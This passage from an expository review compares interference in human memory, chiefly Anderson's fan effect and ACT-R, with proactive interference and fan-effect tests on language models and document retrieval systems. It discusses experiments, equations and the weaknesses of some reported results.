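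$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{1}{1 + k\,e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

where *T* sets how sharply differences in score become differences in weight. If Δ/*T* is 3, the current value wins 91% of the time against 2 old values, 50% against 20 and 6% against 300. Its own score has not changed. The old values win because there are more of them. Adding material about other variables leaves the odds between current and old values as they were, which fits the good results on long prompts without updates.

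This formula gives an S-shaped curve with a nearly straight middle when plotted against the logarithm of *k*. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) offers a simpler derivation, in which all *n* values get equal weight, so accuracy is 1/*n*. This curve is straight only if accuracy is also on a logarithmic scale, so it differs from Wang and Sun's straight line, although Xie equates the two. The 1/*n* rule also predicts 33% accuracy with three values, where Chattaraj and Raj's models averaged 94%.

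Many models encode position in a way that does not guarantee the latest value a large advantage, even though it is closest to the question. They rotate the vectors, which makes an attention score rise and fall in waves as distance grows. In an example from Guo and colleagues with a single wave, a current value one position back is favoured over an old value five positions back by odds of about 6 to 1. If both move five positions further back, the old value is favoured by the same odds. Real attention heads combine many waves and can learn to favour recent entries.

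Chattaraj and Raj suggest instead that early tokens may build up more influence than late ones because every later token can attend to them. They explain the effect of model size on first-value recall by superposition, since a larger model has more room to store early values in directions that hardly overlap. That would be interference through shared storage, but they did not examine any model's internals, and they say they came up with both explanations after seeing the results.

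Guo and colleagues looked inside some small open models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention on old values was 19 percentage points higher when the model answered with an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was about one point and could be chance. Guo and colleagues then took prompts that Qwen had failed and reassigned the earlier values to other variables, and Qwen answered these versions correctly. Copying the key vectors of the earlier values from the successful run into the failed one closed, on average, 49% of the gap between the runs in how far the model favoured the current value over the old one. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, removing attention heads that promoted old values corrected 38% of errors, against 9% for randomly chosen heads. Competition for attention is therefore a cause of the errors in Qwen and Pythia, but nobody has shown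 this for large commercial models.

Compressing a model also makes the problem worse. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) stored the weights of three small models with 4 bits per number instead of 16, a common way to save memory. With 64 values in the stream, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the latest one fell from 81% to 68%, although its average over all the tests fell by only about one point. Across the three models, answers were more often old values. When the values were numbers instead of words, compression did no comparable harm.

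### Newer models

The strongest models now do the basic task well when they have only one variable to report. Guo and colleagues wrote 36 scenarios in which an identifier, such as a meeting room, changed 256 times. GPT-4o gave an old identifier in 32 of them, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at length before answering, were right in all 36, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was right in 34. GPT-5 had scored only 99 out of 188 on latest values in Chattaraj and Raj's test. That test required it to report 46 categories at once, which probably explains much of the difference.

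Newer models still often fail on harder histories. Guo and colleagues also wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, and asked what a slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 of 40 logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18, though nine of Opus's failures were due to a limit on output length. Both models were right on all 40 when they received a summary of the final state. Each move in these logs depends on earlier ones, so a model can also fail by miscalculating a step, and the low scores do not measure interference alone.

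### Attempts at a remedy

People can partly discard outdated material when told to. Wang and Sun tried the same with models by inserting an instruction to forget all previous values of a category. At 100 values per category, this improved results by less than 10 percentage points, and the errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. Reasoning step by step did not help in three of the four pairs of models they compared. They got better results with a faked ending, inserting a question about the current values, an invented answer and the announcement of a new list before continuing the stream. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 values as it normally did with 30 to 45. The effect resembles release from proactive interference, though it works by pushing aside everything before the boundary, including material that a user may need later.

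The wording of the old information also affects accuracy. In dialogues that mentioned an old preference again near the end, Qwen2.5-7B was right only 12% of the time. Guo and colleagues raised this to 63% by stating in the dialogue that the old choice was no longer current. When they left the dialogue unchanged and instead added a note to the question saying that later mentions of earlier choices were not updates, accuracy fell to 7%.

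Xie changes the model itself by adding a gate that learns to reduce attention to outdated entries. His transformer, with fewer than a million parameters, reached 97% accuracy with 10 values and 16.5% with 30. The ordinary version he compares it with was right only 8% of the time even with a single value, when there was nothing to compete with it. It had hardly learned the task, so its low scores are weak evidence about interference.

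Guo and colleagues raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of old values in selected heads, without changing the model's weights. This corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors in Llama-3.1-8B and raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 5% to 81%. A simpler version corrected only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B. The method is limited as a remedy because a separate program must first identify the current value, and because adding that value to the prompt as a reminder worked better in Mistral and most of the Qwen models.

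The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the current value from a model's internal state. On prompts where Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 85% and 82%, respectively. The models' internal states still contained information about the right answer, and shifting attention was often enough to produce it. These are errors of selection, like the old phone number on the form. The invented dissertation titles are different, because Kalai's prompt contained no titles for a chatbot to choose from.

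## The fan effect in people

Interference can make people slower to retrieve a memory without making them forget it. In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson published an experiment that measured this delay. Participants memorised 26 sentences that each put a person in a location, such as "A lawyer is in the park". Some people and locations appeared in one sentence, and others in two or three. A concept's fan is the number of learned facts that include it, and people recognise a fact more slowly when its concepts have a larger fan. Psychologists call this the fan effect.

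Anderson (1983), in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*, describes how he made sure that people knew the sentences before he timed them. After studying the list, they answered questions such as "Where are the lawyers?" and "Who is in the park?" until they could name every location and every person without a mistake. They then took a timed recognition test, answering with one of two keys, in which all the unstudied sentences were recombined foils. The average response times, in seconds, were:

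| Fan of the person | Target, location fan 1 | Target, location fan 2 | Target, location fan 3 | Foil, location fan 1 | Foil, location fan 2 | Foil, location fan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.47 |

People took a quarter of a second longer to recognise a target when both its concepts had a fan of 3 than when both had a fan of 1. Responses to foils took about a tenth of a second longer on average than responses to targets, and showed a similar rise with fan. The times did not rise with every increase in fan, but the person's fan and the location's fan both had an effect. If people had searched memory from only one word of the sentence, such as the first, only that word's fan should have mattered.

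Anderson and a colleague also found the effect with pictures of faces, which they built from interchangeable hair, eyes, mouths and chins. People took longer to judge a face if its features also belonged to other faces they had studied. In another experiment, people learned invented facts about famous figures, for example that Napoleon Bonaparte was a singer. The more invented facts they learned about someone, the longer they took to confirm a true fact they had known for years, such as that George Washington crossed the Delaware. This resembles retroactive interference, except that people still remembered the older facts and only took longer to retrieve them.

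### Dividing activation among facts

Anderson's explanation is that reading "The lawyer is in the park" activates the concepts "lawyer" and "park", and that this activation spreads along links to every fact that contains them. Each concept has a limited amount of activation to pass on. With more links, each fact receives less, and people take longer to recognise it. ACT-R expresses this idea in two equations. The first, which Cao and colleagues also use as the starting point for their tests on language models, gives the activation of a fact *i*:

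$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}, \qquad S_{ji} = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

*B<sub>i</sub>* is the fact's base-level activation, which depends on how often and how recently the person has used it. *W<sub>j</sub>* is the attention that the person gives to cue *j*, *S<sub>ji</sub>* is the strength of the link from that cue to the fact, and *S* is the greatest strength a link can have. The second equation turns activation into a response time:

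$$T = I + F e^{-A_i}$$

*I* is the time for everything except retrieval, including reading the sentence and pressing the key, and *F* scales the retrieval time. If *S* is 1.5, a link's strength is 1.50 for a fan of 1, 0.81 for a fan of 2 and 0.40 for a fan of 3.

In 1999, Anderson and Lynne Reder fitted these equations to the 1974 data. They estimated *I* at about 845 milliseconds and *F* at about 613 milliseconds, with a weight of one third each for the person and the location. The base level and the word "in" are the same for every sentence, so the calculation can leave them out. When both fans are 1, the activation is (1.50 + 1.50)/3 = 1.00, and the predicted time is 845 + 613 × 0.368, or about 1,071 milliseconds. Predictions for the other combinations are calculated the same way. In the table below, each observed time for unequal fans is the average of the two matching cells.

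| Fans of the two concepts | Activation | Predicted time (s) | Observed time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.63 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.54 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 1.36 |

A close match is not surprising when the constants come from the same data. A better test is a prediction about the pattern of the times. With these values, the two equations combine into

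$$T \approx 845 + 226\,(\text{fan}_{\text{person}} \times \text{fan}_{\text{location}})^{1/3}$$

Because the effects of the two fans multiply, raising one fan should add more time when the other is already high. Raising the location's fan from 1 to 3 should add 100 milliseconds if the person's fan is 1, and 144 if it is 3. The observed increases were about 40 and 140 milliseconds, so the increase was larger at the higher fan, as predicted, but the first prediction was too high.

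### Where the logarithm comes from

The term ln(fan) may look like a convenient choice of curve, but it follows from an assumption about what memory is for. Link, Frassinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity*, set out the derivation. It starts from Anderson's rational analysis of memory, which assumes that memory makes a fact available to the extent that the person is likely to need it. The strength of a link then depends on how much the cue raises that likelihood:

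$$S_{ji} = \log \frac{P(i \mid j)}{P(i)}$$

Suppose a person knows *M* facts and is equally likely to need any of them, so that *P*(*i*) is 1/*M*. If the cue "lawyer" appears in two of them, hearing it raises the probability of each to one half. In general, the probability becomes 1/fan, and the strength is log *M* − log(fan). The constant *S* is therefore the logarithm of the number of facts in memory. By that definition, a value of 1.5 would mean that a person knew only four or five facts, but the participants had just learned 26. In practice, researchers choose *S* to fit the data, and its value is a poor measure of how many facts a person knows.

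The derivation also implies that the number of facts is only a stand-in for how likely each fact is. Anderson tested this by having people practise some facts more than others. In each block of the experiment, they might meet the lawyer three times in the church and three times in the bank, and the farmer three times in the house and once each in the store, the forest and the boat. The lawyer has a fan of 2 and the farmer a fan of 4, but the church and the house each account for half of the encounters. People recognised these two kinds of fact about equally fast, and took much longer to recognise facts they had practised less. The fan formula is a special case for facts that people have practised equally.

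### Rejecting a fact that was never studied

Spreading activation alone does not explain how people reject "The doctor is in the park", since they have no such fact to activate. Anderson proposed that they answer no if activation from "doctor" and "park" has not met at a single fact after a certain time. They have to wait longer when the concepts have large fans, because otherwise they would reject facts they had studied but were slow to retrieve. This would explain why foils take longer than targets and why they also show a fan effect.

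Anderson and King tested this idea with pairs of sentences such as "The doctor touched the debutante" and "The doctor amused the lawyer". People then saw a verb and a noun and judged whether the two came from the same sentence. "Touched" and "lawyer" did not, but both are linked to the doctor, so activation can pass from one to the other. People were much slower to reject such combinations, and made more errors, than when the two original sentences had no person in common. When the verb and noun did come from the same sentence, a shared person made no difference. Correct associations thus led some people to accept a combination they had never studied.

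The waiting account also fits a result by Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey. People were quicker to say that they did not know whether John had a rifle when they had learned nothing about it than when they had memorised the sentence "It is not known whether John has the rifle". In the second case they had to retrieve a fact and evaluate it before answering.

### Objects that share a place

In ACT-R, the two fans have the same effect unless people pay more attention to one cue than the other. But in three experiments reported in *Mental Models and the Fan Effect* (Radvansky and Zacks, 1991), people recognised facts about several objects in one location faster than facts about one object in several locations. Adding objects to a location caused little or no delay.

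Their explanation is that people remember situations rather than separate sentences. Someone who learns that a potted palm, a pay phone and a notice board are in the high school can imagine all three in one scene. If she instead learns that the potted palm is in the high school, the hotel and the museum, she has to imagine three scenes, and these compete when she later reads about the palm. Under this explanation, the delay depends on the number of competing scenes, called situation models, and the number of facts matters only when it changes the number of scenes.

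How people group facts into situations seems to depend on what the facts describe. Radvansky (1992), in *Recognition, Recall, and Mental Models*, found that people organised facts about objects by location, but organised facts about people in small locations by person. This makes sense because a small location such as a phone booth usually holds one person at a time, so it is easier to imagine a farmer visiting several phone booths than several people sharing one.

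Anderson and Reder replied in 1999 that ACT-R can produce unequal fan effects if people give more attention to one concept than to the other. For example, if the object has a weight of one half and the location a weight of one sixth, with the other constants as before, the equations give an increase of 165 milliseconds when the object's fan rises from 1 to 3, but only 45 when the location's fan does. Radvansky (1999) answered Anderson and Reder in *The Fan Effect*, defending situation models. Sohn, Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *Differential fan effect and attentional focus*, also connect unequal fan effects to attention.

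The attention account is hard to refute if researchers choose the weights after seeing which fan had the larger effect. Situation models make a firmer prediction, because researchers can usually say beforehand which facts fit into a single scene. They are less useful for predicting the size of a delay in milliseconds, which ACT-R does fairly well. The 1974 data do not show which account is right. For targets, the person's fan had a slightly larger effect than the location's, as situation models predict for people in places such as parks and banks, but for foils the location's fan had the larger effect.

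### Slower or less accurate

Anderson's participants made few errors, and when they pressed the wrong key they usually corrected themselves at once. He attributed these errors to the pressure to answer quickly. This leaves open whether a large fan only delays retrieval or also limits accuracy when people have plenty of time.

To separate the two, researchers use a procedure in which a signal tells people when to respond. By varying the delay before the signal, they can follow accuracy as it rises. They measure it with *d′*, which is calculated from the rates of hits and false alarms and is zero when a person cannot tell targets from foils. The results typically follow a curve of the form

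$$d'(t) = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-\beta(t-\delta)}\right)$$

where δ is the moment at which accuracy begins to rise, β is the rate of the rise and λ is the level it finally reaches. Suppose that δ is 0.4 seconds and λ is 3 for all facts, but that β is 4 per second for a small fan and 2 for a large one. At 0.9 seconds, *d′* would be 2.6 for the small fan and 1.9 for the large one. By 3 seconds, both would be almost exactly 3, and the fan effect would have disappeared.

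Experiments have produced different results. In 2012 Darryl Schneider and Anderson found that a larger fan slowed the rise in accuracy but left the final level unchanged. Cao and colleagues contrast this with a 1977 experiment by Wayne Wickelgren and Albert Corbett, in which accuracy for pairs with a large fan levelled off at a lower level. The difference may be due to Schneider and Anderson's use of thoroughly learned material. Extra time can help a person retrieve a well-learned fact through a weak link, but it can't recover a fact that was never properly stored.

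Link and colleagues repeated the person–location experiment in Dutch and found effects on both speed and accuracy. People learned 24 sentences, and the researchers compared sentences in which both concepts had a fan of 2 with sentences in which one had a fan of 4. Participants in earlier experiments had to list every location for a person, which could have drawn their attention to the fan. Link and colleagues instead asked about one sentence at a time and offered four possible answers. The 134 people in the analysis averaged 83% correct when both fans were 2, 78% when the location's fan was 4 and 79% when the person's was. Response times rose from 1,815 to 1,877 milliseconds.

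The evidence that a large fan makes people miss facts they have studied is firmer than the evidence that it makes them accept recombined ones. A larger fan lowered the hit rate both in the laboratory and online. It raised the false-alarm rate online but had no clear effect on it in the laboratory, which had about half as many participants.

### Similar words in place of repeated ones

In all these experiments, facts interfere because they share a word, a feature or a person. Link and colleagues then tested whether facts also interfere when their words are only similar. In their second experiment, each person and each location appeared in only one sentence. To create a large fan, they put a lawyer, a counsel, a notary and a solicitor in four different places. For a small fan, they used a pair such as an admiral and a colonel. They chose the groups using word embeddings, which are vectors that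 a program learns from a large collection of text, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors.

The 97 people in the analysis responded more slowly when a group had four members. Their average time rose from 1,854 milliseconds to 1,918 when the persons formed the larger group, and to 1,904 when the locations did. Accuracy fell from 93% to 92%. The differences are small, and the statistical evidence is moderate. Depending on the assumptions, the response times were between four and seven times as likely under a model with a fan effect for targets as under one without it. In the first experiment, the ratio was about 35.

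In the second experiment, people also took longer to respond to targets than to foils and made more errors on them, the opposite of the first experiment. Link and colleagues suggest that each word was less familiar because people had seen it in only one sentence. That would make a studied sentence harder to retrieve and a foil easier to reject.

Word embeddings also have a mathematical connection to ACT-R. The strength of a link in the rational analysis is a quantity that linguists call pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two items occur together with how often they would by chance. A common method of learning embeddings, skip-gram, trains vectors to predict which words occur together. If *t* and *c* are the vectors for two words and *k* is the number of random words used as negative examples for each real pair, then

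$$\text{pmi}(t,c) \approx t \cdot c + \log k$$

where *t · c* is the dot product, a measure of how well the vectors match. Link and colleagues trained such vectors on the sentences from their first experiment. The average strength was 1.73 for a fan of 2 and 1.22 for a fan of 4, a difference of 0.51. The ACT-R formula gives ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.69. For the second experiment, they started from embeddings that already reflected ordinary Dutch. There was practically no difference between the groups before training on the sentences, and a difference of 0.17 afterwards, in line with the smaller effect in people.

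The dot products for individual pairs predicted response times slightly better than a simple division into fans of 2 and 4, but the evidence for this was weak. In *Semantic Similarity as Partial Cue-Match*, by Link, Dotlačil and van Maanen, 50 new participants again responded more slowly and less accurately when the groups of similar words were larger, which gives the main finding some further support. The effect was clear in recordings of the brain's electrical activity only after the researchers moved the period of analysis by 50 milliseconds, so the recordings are weaker evidence than the response times.

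If the result holds up, interference in people depends on how similar the cues are in meaning, even when no word is repeated. An overlapping-storage account would predict this, because similar cues would partly retrieve one another's facts.

### Why experts are not slow

When Anderson timed people on facts about politicians, they took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds for Birch Bayh, a senator they knew less about. Later studies with better controls also found faster answers about familiar people. The fan effect seems to imply the opposite, that learning about a subject makes people worse at answering questions about it. A historian who knows a thousand facts about Napoleon should then take far longer to confirm any one of them than a student who knows three. Anderson calls this the paradox of the expert. Knowing more does sometimes make everyday memory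 worse, as when someone who often parks in the same car park cannot remember where the car is today.

Practice explains part of this. People had often encountered the fact that Kennedy was a senator, which raises its base-level activation, *B<sub>i</sub>*. In the response-time equation, a higher base level shortens the whole retrieval time, including the part that depends on fan. With the constants fitted to the 1974 data, raising *B<sub>i</sub>* by 1 reduces the difference between fans of 1 and 3 from 244 to 90 milliseconds.

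Pirolli and Anderson (1985), in *The Role of Practice in Fact Retrieval*, studied the effect of practice over many days. Retrieval became faster as a power function of the number of days, so each further day helped less than the one before. Repeating a fact more than four times within a day added little or nothing. An expert who has met the same facts over many years has had practice spread across days, which is the more useful kind.

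Experts also know how their facts fit together. In 1978 Edward Smith, Nancy Adams and Dennis Schorr compared unrelated facts about a person with facts that belonged to a familiar theme, such as christening a ship. Additional unrelated facts slowed people down, but additional facts that fitted the theme caused little or no delay. People may store related facts together, so that the facts compete less, or they may recognise the theme and answer yes without finding the particular fact.

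A 1980 experiment by Reder and Anderson supports the second possibility. They varied whether the foils fitted the theme people had learned. Someone who has learned only about the ship can easily reject a sentence about a visit to the dentist, because it belongs to another theme. To reject a sentence about a detail of the ceremony that was not on the list, they have to search for the exact fact. The fan effect returned with foils of this second kind. Knowing a theme therefore let people avoid the competition between its facts when the test permitted, but did not remove it.

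In 1983 Reder and Brian Ross asked people to judge whether a statement was consistent with what they had learned, even if they had not studied that statement. On this task the fan effect reversed, and people answered faster when they knew more related facts. Any of those facts could support a yes, so a supporting fact was easier to find when there were more of them. Most questions that experts answer outside a laboratory probably allow this kind of judgement. On a recognition test, however, someone who judges by consistency will also accept statements that fit the theme but were never studied.

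## The fan effect in language models and retrieval systems

A standard language model does the same amount of computation for a one-word answer whether the question is easy or hard, so its response time doesn't measure how hard a fact was to retrieve. Researchers look at the probabilities it assigns to answers instead. A large fan makes people slower to reject a sentence, and the equivalent in a model would be a lower probability for the word "no".

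The log-odds score, which compares the probabilities of "old" and "new", shows differences that a count of right answers misses. A model that gives "new" a probability of 0.98 for one foil and 0.73 for another rejects both, but its scores for them are about −3.9 and −1.0. Researchers can also compare the score with activation in ACT-R, because rational analysis treats activation as the log odds that the person will need the memory.

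### The first test

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, repeated Anderson's 1974 experiment with two open models, Mistral and SOLAR. Each prompt contained 26 sentences, with the same fans of one to three as in Anderson's study. The model then completed a sentence about one combination, such as the doctor and the park, and the researchers recorded the probabilities of "present" and "absent". They tested 50 slightly altered copies of each model and took the median, so that no result depended on one set of weights.

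For combinations not in the list, both models gave "absent" a lower probability when the person had a larger fan. The place's fan had a weaker effect in Mistral and the opposite effect in SOLAR. For combinations in the list, fan made no significant difference. Roberts and colleagues compare this to looking for a card in a deck. Someone who finds the card is sure it is there, but someone who doesn't may have overlooked it, and a common card is easier to overlook than an unusual one.

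People show a fan effect for studied sentences too, so the models match them only partly. Roberts and colleagues see another similarity in that the person's fan affected the models more than the location's did, much as the object's fan had the stronger effect in Radvansky and Zacks's experiments. But the models showed this difference only for absent combinations, and for those combinations the location's fan slowed Anderson's participants more than the person's did. Some absent combinations also included a person or place that was not in the list, which counted as a fan of 0. A model can reject these because a word is new, so part of the correlation may not come from competition between facts.

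Roberts and colleagues had chosen Mistral and SOLAR from six models based on another experiment. In that experiment, a prompt listed half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a particular bird was in the list. When it was not, Mistral and SOLAR gave "absent" a lower probability for birds that people consider typical, such as robins. RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama-2 and Llama-3 showed no significant correlation between typicality and this probability. Roberts and colleagues interpret typicality as a fan that the model acquired in training, but typicality is not a count of facts, and the list was still in the prompt. They also did not give the other four models the person–location test, so their work does not show whether those models have a fan effect in the usual sense.

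Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may be small compared with the probabilities, and that it is unclear whether these effects ever lead a model to a wrong answer.

### GPT-4.1 with fans up to 20

Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 lists of 32 person–location sentences. The model judged 99.1% of the test questions correctly when every person and place appeared once, but 91.5% when each appeared twice. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, showed a similar trend in a single run per condition.

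To test a wider range of fans, the researchers wrote a program that made up names for objects and locations, so that the model could not rely on known associations such as priest and church. At each of seven fan levels (1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 20), the program generated 20 objects and 20 locations and paired them so that each had that fan, which took 20 pairs for a fan of 1 and 400 for a fan of 20. GPT-4.1 read all 980 pairs in random order and then answered a question about each pair and about each of 980 foils that recombined the objects and locations. Five repetitions with new names produced 9,800 answers.

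| Measure | Fan 1 | Fan 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.970 | 0.988 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.169 | 0.525 |
| Average score for targets | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Average score for foils | −4.7 | about 0 |

As fan increased, GPT-4.1 still recognised the pairs it had read, but it accepted more of the pairs it had not read (foils). The false-alarm rate hardly changed between fans of 1 and 2 but rose from 3 onwards. The foils' scores also became more spread out, so more of them were above zero, the threshold for counting an answer as "old".

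The model's ability to tell targets from foils declined less than the rise in false alarms alone would indicate. Calculated from the rates in the table, *d′* was about 2.8 for a fan of 1 and 2.2 for a fan of 20, but it did not fall steadily in between. A second index, which allows the scores of targets and foils to vary by different amounts, did not fall steadily either. Hits and false alarms both rose, so part of the change is that the model answered "old" more readily to any pair whose names have a large fan.

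The results for the two highest fans, 12 and 20, call for caution because there were too few unstudied pairs to use as foils. Twenty objects and 20 locations can form only 400 pairs. With a fan of 20, the list contained all 400, leaving none for foils. With a fan of 12, it left 160 pairs for the 240 foils required. The researchers must have made some foils in another way, perhaps by joining names from different fan levels. If any foils were studied pairs, correct "old" answers to them would have counted as false alarms. The increase that starts at a fan of 3 is more reliable, because there were enough unstudied pairs at the lower levels.

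### Weaker links or greater familiarity

In ACT-R, a larger fan weakens the links to studied facts. When the fans of both cues go from 1 to 20, each link's strength falls by ln 20, or about 3. If the weights of the two cues add up to one, the studied fact's activation also falls by about 3. GPT-4.1's average score for targets instead rose by 1.7.

Global matching predicts something closer to this result. In these models, people taking a recognition test compare the test item with everything they have stored, rather than looking for one particular memory, and answer "old" if the similarities add up to a high enough total. Suppose that a stored pair adds 1 to the total if both its names match the test pair, and 0.1 if only one does. With a fan of 1, a target scores 1, and a foil scores 0.2 because one stored pair shares its object and another shares its location. With a fan of 20, a target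 scores 4.8 (1 from its own stored pair and 0.1 from each of 38 others), and a foil scores 4 (0.1 from each of 40 pairs). The difference is 0.8 in both cases, but someone who answers "old" to any total above 0.6 makes no mistakes with a fan of 1 and accepts every foil with a fan of 20.

In this example the scores of targets and foils rise equally, whereas GPT-4.1's scores rose much more for foils. In simple versions of global matching, a repeated fact should also add noise to every other comparison. But when Cao and colleagues presented one fact in a list up to five times, the model recognised the other facts about as well as before, as people do. This is only weak evidence against those versions, because just one of the 32 facts was repeated.

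Cao and colleagues at one point describe their results as close to ACT-R, but their later argument for global matching is more convincing. They plan to fit both kinds of model to the individual scores. Whichever fits better, a transformer should do well on targets because the exact pair is in the context window and attention heads can match the names in the question against it.

People also accept more recombined foils as fan increases. Cao and colleagues set their results beside two older experiments:

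| | Fan | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 to 20 | 0.970 to 0.988 | 0.169 to 0.525 |
| Reder and Ross, 1983 | 1 to 4 | no consistent decline | 0.09 to 0.22 |
| Wickelgren and Corbett, 1977 | 1 to 2 | 0.98 to 0.90 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

False alarms rose in all three, but in the 1977 experiment people also missed more of the pairs they had studied. They had studied those pairs only briefly and could have forgotten some, whereas every pair was still in GPT-4.1's context. The rise in false alarms is not certain even in people, since the Dutch replication described earlier found it online but not in the laboratory. GPT-4.1 also had a different baseline, wrongly accepting 17% of foils with a fan of only 1, probably because the list was so long. Made-up names are unlikely to be the main reason, because replacing words with nonsense in the 32-sentence lists lowered accuracy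 only from 99.4% to 96.8%.

### Questions that add to the context

GPT-4.1 answered all 1,960 questions of a repetition in one continuous context, so each question followed the full list and all the earlier questions. Its accuracy fell from 91% on the first 280 questions to 67% on the last 280. As with fan, the decline came from false alarms, which rose from 13% to 65%, while hits rose slightly. The model was no more likely to accept a foil after answering "old" than after answering "new", so it was not just repeating its previous answer. The text grew longer as earlier questions accumulated, so the experiment cannot show whether the length of the text or the number of earlier questions caused the decline.

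This decline does not by itself explain the fan effect, because questions about all seven levels came in random order. But the two may reinforce each other. By the end of the test, an object with a fan of 20 has appeared in 20 studied pairs and about 40 questions, compared with one pair and about two questions for an object with a fan of 1. The test therefore makes names with a large fan even more familiar. Researchers could avoid this by asking each question in a fresh context that contains only the list.

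Fan would still be confounded with frequency in a fresh context, because a name with a fan of 20 appears in the list 20 times as often as a name with a fan of 1. Either the number of partners or the number of appearances could make a foil seem familiar. Anderson separated the two in people by having participants practise some facts more than others. For a model, researchers could present one pair 20 times and compare it with 20 different pairs that share an object.

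### People and document search

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches an external store of documents and passes the best matches to the language model. Interference can occur in the search program, before the language model reads anything. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared three search programs with 112 people in *The Interference Gap*. The people studied 60 person–location sentences for five seconds each, did arithmetic for two minutes, and then judged 120 sentences as old or new. The search programs received a person's name and had to rank the right sentence first.

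The researchers assume that the ability to tell a target from its competitors falls with the logarithm of the fan *f*:

$$d'(f) = d'_0 - \frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\ln f$$

Here *d′*<sub>0</sub> is the value of *d′* for a fan of 1, and α/σ is the interference sensitivity, which is larger when each added fact lowers *d′* more. The equation uses ACT-R's logarithm but applies it to accuracy rather than time.

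| | Interference sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.41 | 0.35–0.47 |
| HippoRAG | 0.44 | 0.37–0.51 |
| ColBERTv2 | 0.53 | 0.45–0.61 |
| Dense passage retrieval | 0.67 | 0.58–0.76 |

Dense passage retrieval turns the query and each passage into a single vector and ranks the passages by how well the vectors match. ColBERTv2 compares parts of the query with parts of each passage. HippoRAG, whose design was inspired by the hippocampus, stores people and places as points in a network and searches along the links between them. Only dense passage retrieval differed clearly from people. Its accuracy fell from 94% with a fan of 1 to 58% with a fan of 4, while people's fell from 91% to 72%. Its false-alarm rate also rose more when competitors closely resembled the target, from 12% to 41%, compared with a rise from 8% to 23% for people.

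HippoRAG's result does not show that imitating the brain helps, because its designers introduced a network structure at the same time. Guo, Wu and Yiu point this out and suggest testing a network-based program that is not based on neuroscience.

The comparison with people has a more basic weakness, because people saw the whole sentence and the programs had only the name. If a person has been in two places, the name alone doesn't indicate which sentence is the right one. If targets were chosen at random, a program should average 50% with a fan of 2 and 25% with a fan of 4. Dense passage retrieval scored 76% and 58%, so either the queries contained more than the name or the targets were not chosen at random.

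The published numbers are also inconsistent. The *d′* values for people are 2.84, 2.21 and 1.67 for fans of 1, 2 and 4, which implies a sensitivity of about 0.84, twice the reported 0.41. The formula that converts accuracy to *d′* is meant for yes-or-no answers. It gives a negative *d′*, which means worse than chance, for dense passage retrieval with a fan of 8, where accuracy was 45%. But finding the right sentence among hundreds nearly half the time is far better than chance. Accuracy still fell more steeply for dense passage retrieval than for people, but the figures 0.41 and 0.67 don't reliably measure how much more steeply.

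Dense retrieval may be vulnerable to interference because its vectors vary mostly along a few directions. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) examined three models that produce such vectors, with 384 to 1,024 numbers each. In all three, 17 or 18 directions accounted for 95% of the variation, so many passages have to share a small space. With one model, adding 20 or more passages from the same article as each target made retrieval fail completely. They did not test the dense passage retrieval program itself. They also found that retrieval became less precise as the store grew and likened this to the fan effect, but a store can grow without any one cue acquiring more facts.

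Stories provide a more natural test, because the same people, places and dates recur across chapters. Huet, Houidi and Rossi (2025) built such a test in *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* and report that models struggle with several related events even in texts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) describes versions of the test with 200 and 2,000 chapters, in which a single question can concern as many as 17 chapters. Such a question may also require a longer answer, so a low score could reflect the answer's length as well as interference.

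### Facts learned in training

All of these experiments put the facts in the context window or an external store, so they don't show whether a large fan also makes facts in the weights harder to retrieve. Ordinary training text is poorly suited to testing this, because names with many facts also tend to appear often, and *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) reports that models recall facts better when the text mentions their subject more often. Practice and fan therefore increase together, as they do in the paradox of the expert.

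The closest experiment changes a model's weights directly. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT, a method that calculates how to alter the weights so that the model gives a new answer to a question. They kept the total number of edits to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the same but gave each subject one, two or three new facts. The edits worked less well when each subject had more of them, but the damage to unrelated facts and to the fluency of the model's text did not increase.

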